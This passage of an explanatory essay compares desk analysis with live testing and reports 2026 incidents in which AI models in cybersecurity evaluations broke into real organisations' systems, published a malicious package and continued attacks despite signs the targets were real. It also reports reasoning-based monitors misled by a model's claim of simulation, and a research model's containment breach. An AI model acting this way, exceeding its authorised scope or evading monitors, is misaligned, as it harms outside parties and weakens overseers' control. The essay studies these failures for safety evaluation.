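Those figures are less reassuring than they look because the practice releases a whole program at once. In a program of 1,000 items with ten flaws, GPT-5.4 with the proof prompt would flag about 107 items and miss three or four of the flaws. Claude Opus 5 with the direct prompt would miss, on average, one flaw in every two such programs, but someone would have to check about 420 flagged items in each. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one flaw gets through a program is 98% with GPT-5.4 and 41% with Claude Opus 5. AWS chose its samples to be hard, so error rates are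 probably lower for most programs.

A failed live test may not lower the risk by much either. The AI systems in Yu and colleagues' study succeeded in 19% of runs. If a tester that weak attacked an item with a 27% risk and failed, the risk would fall only to about 23%.

### Five ways to be wrong on paper

The formula needs error rates that hold for the system in question. Several things can make a judgement on paper worse than its published error rates suggest:

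- The document may not match the deployed system. Models in AWS's test flagged code and ignored the network rule that protected it. A reviewer could also make the opposite mistake and trust a rule that an administrator has since removed.
- The reviewer may accept an assurance without checking it, as DeepSeek's model often did in Liu and Gao's experiment.
- The checker may share the author's errors, as may have happened when Pourleyli and colleagues' model confirmed its own suspicions about weak random numbers.
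- People may read silence as safety. Anthropic's tools found nothing more in curl about three weeks before one of its employees reported a serious flaw there.
- The analysis may overstate severity. Curl's maintainers accepted only five of 45 reported vulnerabilities.

Overstating severity mostly wastes time, although a team with a long queue of minor reports may reach a serious one late. The other mistakes can lead people to go ahead with something dangerous, and all of them contributed to a series of incidents at Anthropic in 2026.

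### The tests that were not isolated

Anthropic measures how well a model can attack computer systems before releasing it. In one common exercise, called capture the flag, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret data from another machine. A partner company, Irregular, built some of these exercises. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access.

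The test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the faulty configuration. People assumed the machines were isolated and told the models so as a fact. No model had reached that conclusion by analysing the setup.

Four models went on to break into real organisations' systems across seven runs. Claude Opus 4.7 took data from a company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also attacked real systems. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards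 against cyberattacks that Anthropic builds into its public products.

Anthropic discovered these incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests, before it had identified any of the incidents. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything, so the lack of complaints had not been evidence that the tests were isolated.

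The search also missed an incident. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while preparing records for outside investigators, it came across another set of runs with internet access, which included the incident with Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as severe. This is much better evidence than the first search gave, though Claude might overlook the same things in a record that it overlooks in a test.

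### What re-running the models changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' alignment (how well they behave as their developers intend). It relied largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet a simulation. In September, the company withdrew that account and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written.

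Anthropic got part of the new evidence by restarting the models from points in the original records and changing what they were shown. When Claude Mythos 5 was given clearer signs that the systems were real, its output acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it usually continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing its task.

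The re-runs also weakened the most encouraging finding from July. Anthropic had noted that its newest, unreleased model stopped on its own, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. When researchers restarted that model, it continued the attack in most runs. The original record was accurate, but it showed only one outcome, which was probably due to luck.

Claude Mythos 5's reasoning also misled some automated monitors. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen did so reliably. Others read a model's reasoning afterwards, looking for sabotage and serious recklessness. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, though they caught the rest, because they relied on the model's unchecked claim that the environment was simulated.

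Anthropic's checks before release had found no sign of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. It has since built one, in which Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the rebuilt exercise really is a simulation, so a model that says so is correct.

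Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, as Anthropic points out, but it would not have made the models behave well. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a separate incident with Claude Mythos 5 after deliberately switching on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

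### Attacking the barrier on purpose

Anthropic wrote in July that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Someone can do this without running an attack, by trying each connection instead of relying on a description of it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes training the company's most advanced models without live internet access and having its strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI therefore keeps testing its prediction that the isolation will hold. The testing models can still miss a gap, and they may share blind spots with the models they are meant to contain.

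OpenAI therefore also monitors its frontier models while they run. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the new rules, describes a breach on 20 September in which a research model gained limited internet access. The monitoring system detected the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but someone must first decide to give that order, and in September the decision seems to have taken far longer than the detection.

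### Reviewing a safety argument from the document

Developers also make written arguments that a model is safe enough to use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to document safety in a structured way before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that such arguments can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

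One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a long argument of this kind about the risk that misaligned models cause a catastrophe. It rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that "Threat modeling is sufficient". The threat modeling claim is hard to check from the document, because a danger that Anthropic's staff never thought of wouldn't appear in it. The section includes a review by Claude, which may well catch gaps in the argument but is hardly independent.

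*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) presents an October review by METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from AI. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

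METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A decision-maker who read only that METR agreed would miss that the conclusion depends mainly on what the models can't do, so it may stop being true with the next, more capable model, even if nobody has made a mistake.

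Examples that Anthropic left out of its public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version could have trusted the monitoring too much even if their reasoning was sound.

METR had much more access when it reviewed a different section, on the risk that AI speeds up AI research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive private data and a private version of the report. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Because the two reviews cover different subjects, we can't tell from comparing them how much difference the data made. In a June progress report, however, METR (2026) says its deep access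 let it state a limit on risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

### When paper is the better choice

Live testing is still not always the right choice. Desk analysis takes little enough effort to repeat after every change, and it can be done before there is anything to run.

Live tests can also do harm. When Anthropic ran its exercises to find out how dangerous its models were, the exercises harmed outside companies. In a hospital, even a careful test might make equipment fail while it is keeping a patient alive. The hospital could test a spare machine, but that only helps if the spare has the same settings. If there is no safe copy to test, reading the code and configuration may provide the best available evidence, and it makes sense to handle the remaining uncertainty by adding another barrier or waiting.

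Desk analysis might even have prevented some of the damage at Anthropic. None of the four prompts stated which systems the models were allowed to attack, and anyone checking for this could have noticed. In July the company thought the models would probably never have gone online if the prompts had been clear about it. Its later experiments support this for at least one model, Claude Opus 4.7, which went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.
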